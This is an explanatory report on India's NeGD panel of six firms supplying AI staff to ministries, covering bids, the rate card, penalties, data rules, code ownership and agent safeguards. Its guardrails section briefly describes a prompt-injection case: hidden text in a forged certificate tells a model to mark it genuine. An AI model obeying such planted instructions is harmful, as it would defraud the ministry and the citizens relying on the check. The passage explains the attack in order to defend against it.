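TCS is part of the Tata group and is based in Mumbai. It had 593,798 employees at the end of June 2026, according to Stanciuc's *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers* (2026). The company plans to turn between 1% and 1.5% of them, roughly 5,900 to 8,900 people, into "forward-deployed" AI engineers, who work inside a client's organisation to get AI systems running. NeGD wants much the same arrangement from the firms on its panel. A report by the brokerage UBS, summarised in Prokerala's *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (2026), lists TCS as a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose paid models NeGD might use.

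TCS's best-documented government project is the Government e-Marketplace (GeM), the portal where public bodies buy everyday goods and services. The government chose TCS in August 2023 to build a new version and keep the old one running in the meantime. TCS said at the time that more than 70,000 public bodies were buying over ₹2 trillion of goods and services through GeM from more than 6.5 million sellers. The new portal was meant to handle six times the value of trade within six years and use machine learning to spot possible fraud. The choice of TCS shows that the government trusted it with a critical system, but these were plans announced at the start of the job and don't show how well the new portal worked. TCS also lists passports, pensions, health insurance and financial inclusion among its national programmes of the past two decades. Most of that work is conventional software for handling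 very large numbers of cases rather than AI, but the experience is valuable for connecting AI to government databases.

Kyndryl's experience is in running the infrastructure that such systems depend on. IBM spun off the New York-based company in November 2021. It has tens of thousands of employees worldwide and runs data centres, mainframes, networks and cloud services for other organisations. Its main AI product, Kyndryl Bridge, analyses data from a client's computer systems to predict faults before they cause an outage. In August 2025 Kyndryl announced plans to invest $2.25 billion in India over three years, including an AI laboratory in Bengaluru. The panel member is its subsidiary Kyndryl Solutions. Indian Television's *MeitY empanels six firms to power government AI projects* (2026) gives the subsidiary's bid but no earlier contract with an Indian public body, and quotes nobody from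 the company. Of the six firms, Kyndryl has the least recorded work for Indian ministries. It looks well suited to the shared server for AI models, which needs people who can keep machines running and secure.

### NEC and Innefu Labs: identifying people

NEC, based in Tokyo, has more than 100,000 employees and sells telecoms equipment, IT services and biometrics, the technology of recognising people by their faces, fingerprints or irises. Its face recognition has come first in several tests by NIST. In India, NEC has supplied biometric matching for Aadhaar, the national identity system, which has to check each new applicant against more than a billion records to prevent duplicates. Its Indian subsidiary, the panel member, also worked on Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers pass through checkpoints by showing their faces instead of their documents. The service began in December 2022, and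 the airports NEC worked on included Varanasi and Kolkata. This is the closest match between any firm's record and one of NeGD's six services. NEC's work on documents and language in India is much less visible, and coverage of the panel includes little about the firm beyond its name and bid.

Innefu Labs also works on face recognition, but for the police and security agencies. Tarun Wig, its chief executive, co-founded the New Delhi company in 2010. Innefu says it has more than 100 installations of its products in the Indian subcontinent, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Its paid press release, published by Lokmat Times as *Innefu Labs Empanelled by National e-Governance Division (NeGD) to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026), lists earlier work including the National Terrorism Data Fusion and Analysis Centre, face recognition for several police forces, financial analysis for investigators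 and "predictive policing infrastructure" for the Safe City project in Ahmedabad. A fusion centre combines records from different agencies so that analysts can search them for connections. The release gives no dates, contract values or results for these projects, and a disclaimer states that no editor reviewed it.

Some of this secrecy is understandable. An intelligence agency is unlikely to publish an assessment of its software, and NeGD had agreed to accept client-certified statements about confidential work. But the police tools are the most contested products in any of the six firms' records. Civil-liberties groups in India, including the Internet Freedom Foundation, have objected to police use of face recognition, in part because a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Predictive policing software forecasts crime from past police records, which partly reflect where officers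 chose to patrol, so it can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods.

Wig called the selection "a recognition of fifteen years of work" in sensitive settings and said government needed the same "commitment to security and accountability". In the statement, Wig gave no error rates and did not respond to either objection. A ministry that wants Innefu's staff for a face-matching service would have good reason to ask for test results, particularly because NeGD removed its own limit on false acceptance.

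### CoRover and Cactus: working with language

CoRover, a Bengaluru company led by its founder, Ankush Sabharwal, makes chatbots and voice assistants. Its best-known product is BharatGPT, a generative AI platform for Indian languages. Its longest-running public service is probably AskDisha, the chatbot of the state-owned railway ticketing company IRCTC. AskDisha started in 2018 by answering passengers' questions, and a later version can also book tickets. CoRover says its platform handles more than 100 languages and has affected over a billion lives. The second figure could count people who have used a CoRover chatbot or everyone served by an organisation that has one, and in either case it doesn't measure how often the answers were right.

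CoRover presents BharatGPT as "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that India controls, though this is truer of some parts of the system than others. CoRover has announced funding from Google DeepMind and is building a language model for government services on Gemma, Google's family of open models. In February 2026 it also announced a large deployment that uses Nvidia's speech technology and a desktop machine built on Nvidia hardware. Chowdhary (2026) opened an interview with Sabharwal, *AI sovereignty can coexist with global collaboration*, by asking whether BharatGPT was India's own AI or "just ChatGPT with an Indian wrapper". The foreign components don't affect CoRover's place on the panel, because NeGD never required Indian models. A ministry could still run the software on its own machines, which would address most worries about where the data goes.

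The armed forces seem to have accepted the argument. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army selects CoRover.ai to build Sovereign AI Lab powered by BharatGPT* describes a laboratory for the Department of Military Affairs where personnel will learn to build AI agents. The article relies on Sabharwal's account of the laboratory's purpose, so it is evidence that the laboratory was ordered, not that it has produced results. In autumn 2026, after joining the panel, CoRover won a separate NeGD contract for a national AI assistant. Sabharwal still emphasises language above all, and argues in i24NEWS's *India has a different ambition in the global AI race* (2026) that tools in local languages can bring AI to more Indians.

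Cactus, the least obvious choice for the panel, is a Mumbai firm that built its business around scientific publishing. Its Editage brand helps researchers edit and publish their papers, and it also sells AI tools for academic work. Tofler's company-register page, *Cactus Communications Private Limited*, gives revenue of ₹300–400 crore for the year to March 2024 and lists subsidiaries in countries including Japan, the United States and China. Cactus's announcement about the panel names three Indian public institutions as users of its AI tools: the management institutes in Kozhikode and Nagpur and the National Institute of Technology in Calicut. Cactus also mentions experience with government but doesn't name a ministry or project. Universities are a fairly easy place to start public-sector work, because researchers can usually spot a bad summary of a paper more easily than citizens can spot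 a bad summary of a pension rule.

In ThePrint's *IT company CACTUS to provide AI systems to support govt-led digital initiatives* (2026), Cactus's chief executive, Akhilesh Ayer, proposed an app that would let police officers find a clause of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's new criminal code, in any Indian language. Cactus also plans a moderation engine to scan its systems' inputs and outputs for abuse, sexual content and signs of violence or self-harm. That would be useful on a public chatbot, but it would not catch the main danger in the police app, which is that it returns the wrong clause or mistranslates the right one.

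### Which Cactus company joined the panel

Early reports of the selection named the firm as Cactus Communications. Later ones, including those by ThePrint on 28 April and ANI in July, named Cactus Technology Solutions Pvt. Ltd., which is the panel member's correct name and the one the company used in its own announcement. SamSearch's *India's MeitY reopens empanelment for AI vendors to support Digital India initiative* (2026) also names Cactus Technology Solutions as the winner of a later contract.

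Cactus Technology Solutions is a separate company from Cactus Communications, although the company's announcement says it was "formerly known as Cactus Communications". Cactus Communications' *Notice of Hearing of Petition* (2026) lists both companies at the same address, each with its own registration number. Indian registration numbers include the year of incorporation, which is 2002 for Cactus Communications and 2025 for Cactus Technology Solutions. In December 2025 the two asked the National Company Law Tribunal to approve a demerger, which would transfer a business from Cactus Communications to Cactus Technology Solutions.

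A company formed in 2025 could not by itself have met NeGD's requirement of three years in operation. Bids closed on 27 January 2026, before the tribunal was due to hear the petition on 13 February. Most likely, Cactus Communications submitted the bid using its own record, and its place passed to the newer company with the business. This would also explain why the early reports used the old name. This is an inference, because neither the notice nor the announcement identifies the company that signed the bid.

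The distinction matters to a ministry mainly when it signs an order, because Cactus Technology Solutions must supply the staff and the performance guarantee, while the two decades of experience come from Cactus Communications.

### Who wrote the July press release?

ANI based its July report on a "press release" without saying who issued it. The website NewKerala, which carried the report, displayed one sentence as a quotation and labelled it "MeitY Press Release". But the same sentence appears in the body of the article without quotation marks or attribution to the ministry, so the label may be the website's guess.

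CoRover, or a publicist working for it, is a more plausible source for the report than a ministry, although nothing in it proves this. The report lists CoRover first among the six firms, ahead of TCS, and calls it "one of the key players". It describes CoRover's products and its future role in helping ministries, but doesn't describe the other five firms at all. A ministry announcing its own panel would have little reason to do this, especially more than two months after the panel began.

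The report describes the panel's scope as the "complete AI lifecycle", from strategy and consulting to technical support. But NeGD had told bidders in December that the panel was for supplying staff, so the wider description does not show that the ministry decided to expand the scope.

### How the records match the work

Set against the services that NeGD listed, the six firms complement one another fairly well:

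| Work wanted | Closest experience | Weakness in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Document summaries | Cactus, with tools for academic texts | No named ministry project |
| Chatbots | CoRover, with AskDisha and BharatGPT | Reach comes from the firm's own figures |
| Voice form-filling | CoRover, with voice assistants | No error rates by language |
| Reading scanned forms | TCS, with passport and pension systems | Related experience, not proof of OCR work |
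| Face matching | NEC, with Aadhaar and Digi Yatra; Innefu, with police systems | Innefu's work is known mainly from its own release |
| AI agents | CoRover, with the military laboratory | A plan, with no results yet |
| Shared server for AI models | Kyndryl and TCS | No comparable Indian government AI server |

The most surprising gap is in reading scanned forms. Indian government offices have enormous quantities of paper, and reading it was one of NeGD's main aims, yet none of the six firms is known chiefly for this. TCS, with nearly 600,000 employees, very probably has people with the skills. The gap may also reflect what firms publicise, since they advertise chatbots more eagerly than software for reading forms.

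The match matters less than it would if ministries were buying products. A ministry that asks for a speech engineer gets a person, not BharatGPT, and that person may never have worked on the projects in the firm's press releases. CoRover's experience helps only if the people it sends have that experience or can draw on colleagues who do. Interviews with candidates are therefore a better guide than the firm's reputation. Hiring individuals also helps explain how a company of CoRover's size can compete with TCS for a single post, even though it could hardly take over a system as large as GeM.

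## What the government pays, and how the price was set

Innefu Labs set the price for the whole panel by bidding ₹40.67 lakh. The other five firms had asked for more, and each had to come down to Innefu's rates to get a place. The bids, as *MeitY empanels six firms to power government AI projects* gives them, were far apart:

| Firm | Bid (₹ lakh) | Average per role (₹ lakh) | Cut needed to match Innefu |
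|---|---|---|---|
| Innefu Labs | 40.67 | 3.39 | – |
| TCS | 42.89 | 3.57 | 5% |
| NEC | 48.98 | 4.08 | 17% |
| Cactus | 52.74 | 4.40 | 23% |
| Kyndryl | 55.70 | 4.64 | 27% |
| CoRover | 69.00 | 5.75 | 41% |

Each sum is a firm's total monthly price, before tax, for one person in each of the twelve roles, not the value of a contract. Innefu's bid of ₹40.67 lakh covers twelve people for one month, at an average of about ₹3.39 lakh each. The same amount would pay for one person for a year at that average rate. Goods and services tax, normally 18% on this kind of work, raises the monthly average to about ₹4 lakh per person.

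The cuts in the table apply to the totals, and a firm's prices for single roles may have changed quite differently. If Kyndryl quoted less than Innefu for a data engineer, it must now charge more than it quoted. In the tender, NeGD forbade the panel firms to offer staff at any rate "differing from" the common card, so they can't charge less than the card rate or more, and even a ministry with a very large order can't bargain for a discount.

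### Fixing the rate card

NeGD kept this method when it amended the tender. In December it confirmed that L1 meant the lowest cumulative total, and it repeated the rule under the revised price form. It also rejected one bidder's request to protect quality and prevent underpricing by setting a minimum price for each role.

A month later, in January, NeGD partly met that request by adding a clause on "abnormally low" prices. It could ask a bidder with such a price for a detailed breakdown, reject the bid if the firm failed to show that it could do the work at that price, and move on to the next firm. The clause sets no threshold. Innefu's total would have been hard to call abnormal because TCS's was only 5% higher, regardless of the four larger bids.

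NeGD promised in the tender to publish a standard rate card, and it told a bidder that all qualified firms would see the L1 rates. The panel's entry in NeGD's public register gives dates but no prices, and the reported bids are totals, so the ₹3.39 lakh average is only a rough guide to the price of any one role. An architect with ten years' experience presumably costs much more, and a data engineer with three years' experience somewhat less.

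The monthly rate has to cover the person's salary, statutory benefits, insurance, training and equipment, and the firm's overheads. The rate is the same whether the person works in a government office or at home. NeGD gave three bidders different answers about travel. It agreed with one that the client would pay the actual cost of trips away from a person's base, referred another to the clause that includes incidental expenses in the monthly rate, and told a third that each request would address the matter. A firm would be wise to settle who pays for travel before it sends anyone across the country.

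The original tender's table of rates set lower experience minimums than its main list of roles, such as eight years for an architect instead of ten. Firms could therefore have priced the same role at different levels of experience. After a bidder pointed out the mismatch, NeGD made the revised price form, which required ten years for an architect, the basis for all bids.

The rate card may not stay at ₹40.67 lakh for the whole term. NeGD originally described the rates as firm but allowed itself to raise or lower them. In December it replaced that provision with "Rate Revision for 10% annually shall be proposed", and reserved the right to vary the percentage. The wording leaves unclear who proposes the increase and whether NeGD has to accept it. In the same document, NeGD told a bidder that the L1 rates would apply for the duration of the panel and that it did not expect to lower them.

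If a 10% rise goes through in April 2027, the total will be ₹44.74 lakh, more than TCS originally asked for. A second 10% rise, in the possible third year, would take it to ₹49.21 lakh, slightly above NEC's bid. Firms that join later must match the rate card in force when they apply.

### The lowest total and the cheapest team

NeGD's formula counts each role once, but few real projects need exactly one person of each kind. Suppose there are only two roles and two bidders, with these monthly prices in lakh rupees:

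| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| One architect | 4 | 5.5 |
| One engineer | 3 | 2 |
| Total used to choose L1 | **7** | 7.5 |
| Team of one architect and five engineers | 19 | **15.5** |

Firm A wins and every firm must charge its prices, so Firm B can no longer offer engineers at ₹2 lakh. A ministry that wants one architect and five engineers pays ₹19 lakh a month, 23% more than it would at Firm B's prices.

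The real list has the same weakness. Six of the twelve roles are senior (the architect, the programme manager and the four leads), so they make up half the entries in the total, although a typical software team has several engineers for each lead. A bidder could quote low for architects, whom ministries will rarely order in large numbers, and recover the money by charging more for engineers. Procurement specialists call this unbalanced bidding. There is no public evidence that Innefu did this, and checking would require the price of each role in both its bid and the losing bids.

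The choice of formula could easily have decided who came first. Innefu's total price for the twelve roles was ₹2.22 lakh a month lower than TCS's. If NeGD had counted the four engineering posts and the data scientist twice, TCS would have won as long as its prices for those five roles averaged at least about ₹45,000 a month less than Innefu's.

NeGD would have needed a demand forecast to weight the roles, and it had given bidders none. But even a rough guess at an ordinary team, with more engineers than leads, would have been closer to what ministries are likely to buy than a team with one person in each role.

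### Specialists at one and a half times the engineer's rate

The AI/ML engineer's rate matters more than the formula accounts for, because it also sets the price of specialists outside the twelve roles. When NeGD approves such a specialist, for example a speech-recognition engineer, the firm bills 1.5 times the AI/ML engineer's rate. If that rate were ₹3 lakh a month, the specialist would cost ₹4.5 lakh, more than the architect in charge of the project at Firm A's prices. At Firm B's prices, the specialist would cost ₹3 lakh, little more than half as much as the architect.

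The multiplier allows higher rates for scarce skills, but NeGD left its scope vague. In the December corrigendum, NeGD defined the specialist roles mainly by reference to a list in the scoring rules, but it also deleted that list. It told a bidder that the list was only illustrative and that it would identify such roles as the need arose. In two other answers, it wrote that extra roles would get the ordinary engineer's rate unless it approved something else. These answers probably mean that the 1.5 multiplier applies only if a firm first gets NeGD's written approval, and that the ordinary engineer's rate applies otherwise.

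### Ordering a team

After the firms answer a Resource Deployment Request, the buyer compares the candidates' suitability, experience and any ratings from earlier work on the panel. Each person it chooses works only on that project.

The deadlines are harder to follow. NeGD put different figures in different clauses of the original tender, and changed only some of them in December:

| Step | Main deadline | Other figures in the rules |
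|---|---|---|
| Propose candidates | 30 working days | 15–20 working days |
| Put the chosen person in place | 60 calendar days (30 working days before December) | 20 calendar days in one clause; 30 days in the penalty table |
| Supply a specialist outside the twelve roles | 120 days (added in December) | – |
| Replace someone who leaves | 45 days (15 working days before December) | 15 days in the penalty table; 10 days in the clause on late replacements |

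Bidders spotted most of these mismatches. NeGD generally referred the bidders to the corrigendum, so the longer December deadlines presumably apply. The corrigendum did not change the time allowed for proposing candidates. When one firm asked whether the 15–20 day limit covered senior people such as architects, who are hard to find, NeGD referred it to the original tender. A ministry can avoid disputes over deadlines by writing its own dates into the request.

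NeGD also offers a bonus for speed. A firm that has its people in place within 30 calendar days of the request earns an extra 5% on the first month's invoice. In the original tender it had only 15 days. Even the longer period is tight, because 30 working days is about six weeks, so the bonus expires before the time for proposing candidates does. To earn it, a firm must find someone almost at once, and the ministry must hold its interviews and make its choice just as fast. (Another clause of the tender bars firms from claiming "incentives" at all, but it can hardly cancel a bonus that NeGD itself extended in December.)

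The fixed price could hurt a ministry when someone leaves and has to be replaced. The original tender required the replacement to be at least as qualified and experienced as the person who left, but NeGD told bidders in December that a replacement need only meet the minimum for the role. A ministry might choose an AI/ML engineer with nine years' experience over five other candidates, then three months later receive one with four years' experience at the same monthly rate. It can reject someone who is not competent, but it can't insist on another engineer with nine years' experience unless it has negotiated that separately.

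### One quarter with a ₹10 lakh team

A team of one lead at ₹4 lakh a month and two engineers at ₹3 lakh each would cost ₹10 lakh a month. These rates are invented, but they are in line with the average on the card. A one-year order for this team would be worth ₹1.2 crore before tax, and the 3% performance guarantee would be ₹3.6 lakh. The guarantee runs until 180 days after the job ends.

If the order goes through NeGD, 40% of the payment depends on deliverables. The firm bills the other 60%, or ₹6 lakh, each month with timesheets and attendance records. At the end of the quarter it submits the agreed outputs, such as part of a model, a dashboard, documents and a test report. If the buyer accepts them all, it pays another ₹12 lakh.

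Now suppose that one engineer resigns at the end of the first month and the replacement arrives a month later. The buyer also finds fault with one of the four outputs, each worth a quarter of the deliverable payment. The two versions of the quarter compare as follows, in lakh rupees:

| Payment | All goes well | Engineer leaves, one output falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, month 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
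| Staff, month 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Staff, month 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Deliverables | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | **30.0** | **25.2** |

The empty post costs the firm ₹1.8 lakh, 60% of the engineer's monthly rate, assuming the vacancy doesn't also reduce the deliverable payment. The faulty output costs ₹3 lakh, but the firm may receive that money later, because NeGD withholds payment for incomplete work until the firm corrects it.

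Even in the good version, if the firm's salaries and other costs come to ₹8 lakh a month, it is at least ₹6 lakh out of pocket by the end of the quarter. NeGD then allows itself seven working days to check the paperwork and up to 30 days after acceptance to pay. So the deliverable share for work done in the first week of the quarter can arrive about four months later.

Firms tried to shorten the wait for payment by proposing a 15-day deadline after each invoice, interest of 2% a month on late bills, and automatic acceptance of any output the client had not challenged within two weeks. NeGD agreed to none of these terms. TCS can finance the wait without much trouble, but a company of CoRover's size might have to turn down a second or third order until the buyer has paid for the first.

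NeGD left the outputs to be defined in each request. In December it also moved the related targets and penalties to quarterly meetings with the firm, where both sides must agree on them. This is fairer to the firm than an imposed target, particularly when the team is waiting for a ministry's data, but it also means that a firm can start work without knowing exactly what it must do to earn 40% of its fee. If the two sides disagree about a payment, the firm can appeal to NeGD's programme director. One clause of the tender makes the director's decision final, but another provides for arbitration.

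### Penalties

Apart from the 40%, NeGD set four penalties, all of which come out of the monthly staff payment:

| Failure | Deduction |
|---|---|
| The team starts late | 0.5% of the staff payment for each week |
| Someone is present less than 90% of the time, apart from approved leave | Pay for the time missed |
| A replacement is late | 5% of the person's monthly billing until the replacement starts |
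| A report on whether AI suits a ministry's problem is late | 2% of the responsible person's monthly billing for each report |

In the November tender, each of these had its own limit of 5% of the month's staff payment. One bidder noted that the limits added up to 20% and asked for a combined ceiling of 10%. NeGD told the bidder to follow the original tender, but its corrigendum capped total staff-related penalties at 5%, lower than the bidder had requested.

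For the ₹10 lakh team, 5% of the staff payment is ₹30,000 a month, and a late start costs ₹3,000 a week. These sums are unlikely to change how a firm behaves. The revenue it loses while a post is empty and the ₹12 lakh that depends on finished work are much stronger reasons to hurry.

Two older rules fit badly with the cap. Under the clause on late replacements, which NeGD left in place, a firm forfeits a full week's billing for each week of delay, up to four weeks. For an engineer at ₹3 lakh a month, that is about ₹70,000 a week, more than twice the monthly cap for the whole team. If the cap also covers pay for time missed, the firm in the example above could argue that the buyer may deduct only ₹30,000 for the missing engineer instead of ₹1.8 lakh, and the ministry would then be paying for somebody who was not there. NeGD surely did not intend this. A separate clause on staff payments provides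 for a full deduction when a post is vacant, which is the more sensible rule to follow.

The December changes removed the harshest penalty. Originally, if NeGD was dissatisfied with a substitute, it could end the contract, recover everything it had paid and also claim the full contract value. Now it can withhold payment only on the request in question. NeGD also gave up its right to send independent auditors to check, among other things, that firms were charging the common rates, though it can still audit invoices.

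### One price, and the lowest price

The case for uniform rates is strong. An official can price a team from the rate card in a few minutes and check an invoice against it. A small state department pays the same as a large central ministry, and a well-connected firm can't charge one client double. Nobody has to negotiate, which removes a delay and an opportunity for corruption.

These advantages come from having a single price, which need not be the lowest that any qualified firm offered. NeGD could have taken the average of the six bids, ₹51.66 lakh, and kept the speed and transparency. It would have paid 27% more than on Innefu's card, and firms that expected an average would have had a reason to bid high. The lowest bid is harder to inflate and easier to defend to an auditor, but it lets the firm with the lowest costs, or the most optimistic view of them, determine what every other firm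 can pay its staff.

The firms receive an average of ₹40.67 lakh a year for each person on the rate card. If overheads, benefits, idle time between jobs and profit take up 30% of that, about ₹28.5 lakh is left for salary. If they take up 40%, about ₹24.4 lakh is left. Either salary is comfortably above what Indian IT-services companies usually pay engineers with three or four years' experience, but much less attractive to a senior AI architect in Bengaluru, whom foreign technology companies also want to hire. The card will have a higher rate for the architect than for the engineer, but if Innefu kept its senior rates low to win on the total, the firms will struggle most to hire senior specialists, who are the hardest to find.

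The common objection that lowest-price buying drives away skilled staff therefore probably applies here mainly to architects, leads and specialists. TCS's bid is also evidence against applying it to all skilled staff, because the company knows the cost of engineers as well as anyone and offered to do the work for almost the same price as Innefu.

All six firms accepted the rate card, but this does not show that the rates are workable. CoRover took a 41% cut from its bid, so it would lose money supplying the people it had priced unless its costs were below 59% of that bid. It may have bid with a large margin, or it may plan to send less expensive people who still meet the minimums. It may also value a place on the panel for the contacts and publicity, and expect to fill few posts.

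NeGD has limited means of preventing that last strategy. A firm that rarely answers requests risks a poor rating in NeGD's annual review, which can lead to fewer orders or suspension. A firm can give 60 days' notice to leave once it has finished its current work and has NeGD's approval. Firms risked little by accepting the card, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they can fill every role at those rates.

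Competition between the six firms protects ministries to some extent. The fixed rate gives each firm a reason to offer the cheapest person the buyer might choose, but its five rivals can offer someone better. They can't, however, offer someone whose salary exceeds the rate. If the rate for a role is too low, all six will send weak candidates or none, and interviewing more of them will not help.

The finance ministry's rules give the critics some support. India's General Financial Rules (2017), which govern central government spending, describe lowest-cost selection as suitable for standard or routine consulting work. For work where quality is the main concern, they provide for a combined score for quality and price. NeGD used quality only as a qualifying test, and marks above the required 75 had no effect on the rates.

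Some of the panel's work, such as testing software or moving data, is routine, but designing an AI agent that handles citizens' documents is not. NeGD may have regarded the whole exercise as hiring staff, which falls under different rules from consulting, although it cited the ministry's consultancy manual when it limited the firms' liability in December. For services other than consulting, the finance ministry's instructions of October 2021 allow quality to count for at most 30%, and only if the buyer has formally justified counting it.

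Scoring price and quality together could have changed whose bid set the rate card. Under the usual method, the cheapest bidder, Innefu, gets 100 points for price and the others get proportionally fewer, which gives TCS 94.8 and CoRover 58.9. If quality had counted for 70%, TCS would have overtaken Innefu with a technical score just over two marks higher, and CoRover with one about 18 marks higher. Both leads were possible because qualified firms' technical scores could range from 75 to 100. If quality had counted for 30%, TCS would have needed a lead of about 12 marks, and none of the other four could have caught Innefu even with a perfect score. So if NeGD had treated the work as staff supply and given quality the most weight the rules allow, the rate card would have been either Innefu's or TCS's, whose total was 5% higher.

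## Rules on data, security and responsibility for the AI systems

The firms' staff will handle citizens' documents, voices and faces, and the tender has long sections on what they may do with that data. In December NeGD loosened these rules by giving up its right to inspect the firms and limiting what a firm has to pay when something goes wrong.

| Rule | November 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
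| Where data may go | India only, unless NeGD approves a transfer in writing | Unchanged |
| Reporting a data breach | Within 24 hours of detection | Unchanged |
| Non-disclosure agreements | One for each person | Clause unchanged, but NeGD told a bidder that the firm's agreement covers everyone |
| Confidentiality after the panel ends | Five years | Unchanged |
| Inspection of firms' offices and systems | By NeGD or independent auditors | Deleted |
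| Keeping project records | Six years | Unchanged |
| Compensating NeGD for losses | No limit | Up to the fees for the order, with exceptions |

NeGD revised the liability rules again in January 2026, so the last row gives only the December position.

### Can the staff use foreign AI models?

NeGD wants to be able to switch to paid models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, but its two clauses on where data may go differ on whether it can leave India. Clause 6.14.3 requires all data to stay in India on approved infrastructure and bars anyone from sending it abroad without NeGD's written approval. Clause 7.19 requires firms to store and process all project data in India, including model outputs, without exception. NeGD changed neither clause in December.

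Read strictly, clause 7.19 forbids using any model that runs on servers abroad, even to summarise a public circular. NeGD probably meant its power to approve transfers to apply here too, but a cautious firm would want NeGD to confirm that.

A paid model would satisfy both clauses if it were hosted in one of Amazon, Microsoft or Google's data centres in India and the supplier never passed requests to another country when its Indian machines were busy. MeitY has approved cloud services from all three companies for government use. The ministry would have to check both conditions for each model, because suppliers don't offer every model in every location.

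Data stored in India isn't entirely under Indian control if an American company holds it, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents.

It is also unclear who gives permission when a ministry hires from the panel directly. The ministry doesn't have to tell NeGD about the order, yet only NeGD can approve a transfer abroad. The ministry would have to ask NeGD for approval or do without the foreign model.

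### Breaches and audits

Under its contract, a firm has 24 hours after a breach to tell NeGD and seven working days to submit a report on how it will fix the problem. The 24-hour deadline is looser than the general law. Since 2022, the cybersecurity agency CERT-In has required companies and public bodies to report many kinds of incident within six hours of noticing them.

The tender's day-to-day data rules are fairly standard. Firms must encrypt data, use it only for the project, and remove names and other identifiers from training data when the model doesn't need them. When a project ends, they must certify that they have deleted every local copy. They must also send regular compliance reports "as specified in the", but the tender's sentence is cut off there.

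Until December, the terms would have let NeGD check all this by visiting the firms. Several bidders objected that their offices and systems also held other clients' data. One proposed allowing inspections with ten days' notice, no access to other clients' data, and no auditors from competing companies. NeGD instead deleted the inspection clauses, along with the 30-day deadline for fixing faults that auditors found. Firms must still keep timesheets, payroll and project documents, and show them on request.

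The lack of an inspection right matters less when the work takes place on government machines, which a ministry can inspect without anyone's permission. But remote staff use computers that the firm supplies. If an engineer copies a few thousand identity documents onto a laptop to test a model at home, the ministry has to rely on the firm's certificate that the copies have been deleted. The ministry could write an inspection right into its own order, but a firm might well refuse because NeGD has dropped the same right.

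### Who owns the code?

Under NeGD's original tender, the public body placing an order would hold the rights to everything produced under that order, including software, algorithms and databases, unless it and the firm agreed otherwise in writing. NeGD also classed AI models as government property. Firms had to put their source code on OpenForge, the government's code-sharing site, within 30 days and under an open-source licence. A firm that wanted to keep part of its code secret had to deposit a copy with OpenForge or another third party. The ministry would get that copy if, for example, the firm went bankrupt or stopped maintaining the software.

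NeGD later softened the publication rule, telling a bidder that it would decide for each piece of work what goes on OpenForge. The December amendments also made ownership less clear. NeGD added a paragraph letting firms keep their methods, know-how and "frameworks", including those they develop during the work, but in another new paragraph it claimed the rights to whatever the deployed staff produce.

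The two paragraphs conflict over AI agents, because NeGD wants a framework for building agents that many ministries can reuse. If a CoRover engineer writes this framework, CoRover can cite the first paragraph and NeGD can cite the second. The government probably owns the software, since NeGD told a bidder that the government owns anything developed specifically under the contract, while CoRover keeps the general method and can use it for other customers. The old and new clauses differ on whether the rights go to NeGD or to a ministry that orders directly, so such a ministry should settle this too.

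### Safeguards for AI agents

NeGD requires human approval before an agent does anything irreversible, but it did not define "irreversible" or say who should approve. Submitting an application is an obvious case, and sharing a document is a less obvious one. Once a private education app has a copy of a student's marksheet, nobody can be sure of getting it back, even though programmers usually treat fetching a file as harmless. In an outside company's app, approval before sharing may therefore protect people more than approval before submitting.

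The student is the best person to notice that the agent has picked the wrong document. Other decisions may need an official, but someone who approves 600 requests in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and people who have seen hundreds of correct results in a row tend to stop looking closely.

Limited access is a stronger protection because it works even if the model does something wrong and the official isn't paying attention. NeGD asks for role-based access control, which gives each user or program only the permissions its job requires. If an agent has permission to fetch only school certificates, DigiLocker will reject its request for a medical record.

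After a mistake, an investigator would use the agent's log, or audit trail, to see which document it fetched and who approved the next step. NeGD set no period for keeping this log. The six-year rule covers "deployment logs", but it lists them with timesheets and payroll, so they are probably staff records.

None of the panel's twelve roles is for the human operators who take over when an AI agent gets stuck. The ministry must find these operators elsewhere, because without them escalated cases would just wait in a longer queue.

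### The guardrails that bidders had to describe

Guardrails are checks around a model that block or correct harmful behaviour. Bidders had to describe theirs in the written proposal, for 5 of the 100 marks, and again in the presentation. A firm could have scored none of those 5 marks and still passed. In December NeGD named four problems for the guardrails to address: prompt injection, bias, hallucinations and leaks of personal data.

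In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A forged certificate might contain, in tiny white letters, an instruction to mark it as genuine. The model receives the ministry's instructions and the certificate as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction instead of the ministry's. Filters catch many of these attacks but not all, which is another reason to limit what an agent can access.

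A system is biased if it works worse for some groups than for others. For example, speech software trained mainly on men in cities may make more errors with women in villages, and an average error rate would hide the difference.

Hallucinations are especially dangerous in a chatbot that people trust because the government runs it. If it makes up a scholarship deadline, a student may miss the real one. NeGD plans to have chatbots answer from official documents. This reduces the risk, especially if the chatbots show the passage they used, but they can still misstate what it says.

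To prevent leaks, software can mask personal data before it reaches the model, for instance by replacing an identity number with a row of Xs. The agent's audit log must be masked too, or it becomes a second store of personal data.

The November tender also asked for off-topic detection, which would stop a pensions chatbot from giving medical advice. The December list does not include this requirement.

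Firms on the panel must follow the government's responsible AI guidelines and supply reports on bias, hallucinations and safety for generative models. One bidder wanted to promise only its best efforts, but NeGD refused, calling ethical, unbiased and accountable practices "integral compliance conditions". No model is entirely free of bias, however, and NeGD did not say how much it would accept. A ministry could more easily enforce a numerical limit set in its own order, such as the largest acceptable gap between the error rates for men and women.

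### A pensioner whose face doesn't match

Suppose a state pension office asks pensioners to prove once a year, with a phone camera, that they are still alive. Savitri is 74, and her stored photo is twelve years old. The software fails to match her face to the photo, and her pension stops.

Face-matching software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and rejects any pair below a set threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine people. If the software wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users, an office that checks 500,000 pensioners a year will turn away 5,000 of them. NeGD never set a limit for this error, so a pensioner who is wrongly rejected can't point to a standard that the system failed to meet.

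An engineer from one of the panel firms built the service. Under the December terms, the firm has to compensate NeGD only for direct losses caused by its own or the engineer's negligence or serious breach of contract, up to the fees for that order. This limit does not apply to fraud, breaches of confidentiality or violations of data protection law, but a wrong match that leaks no data is not clearly any of these.

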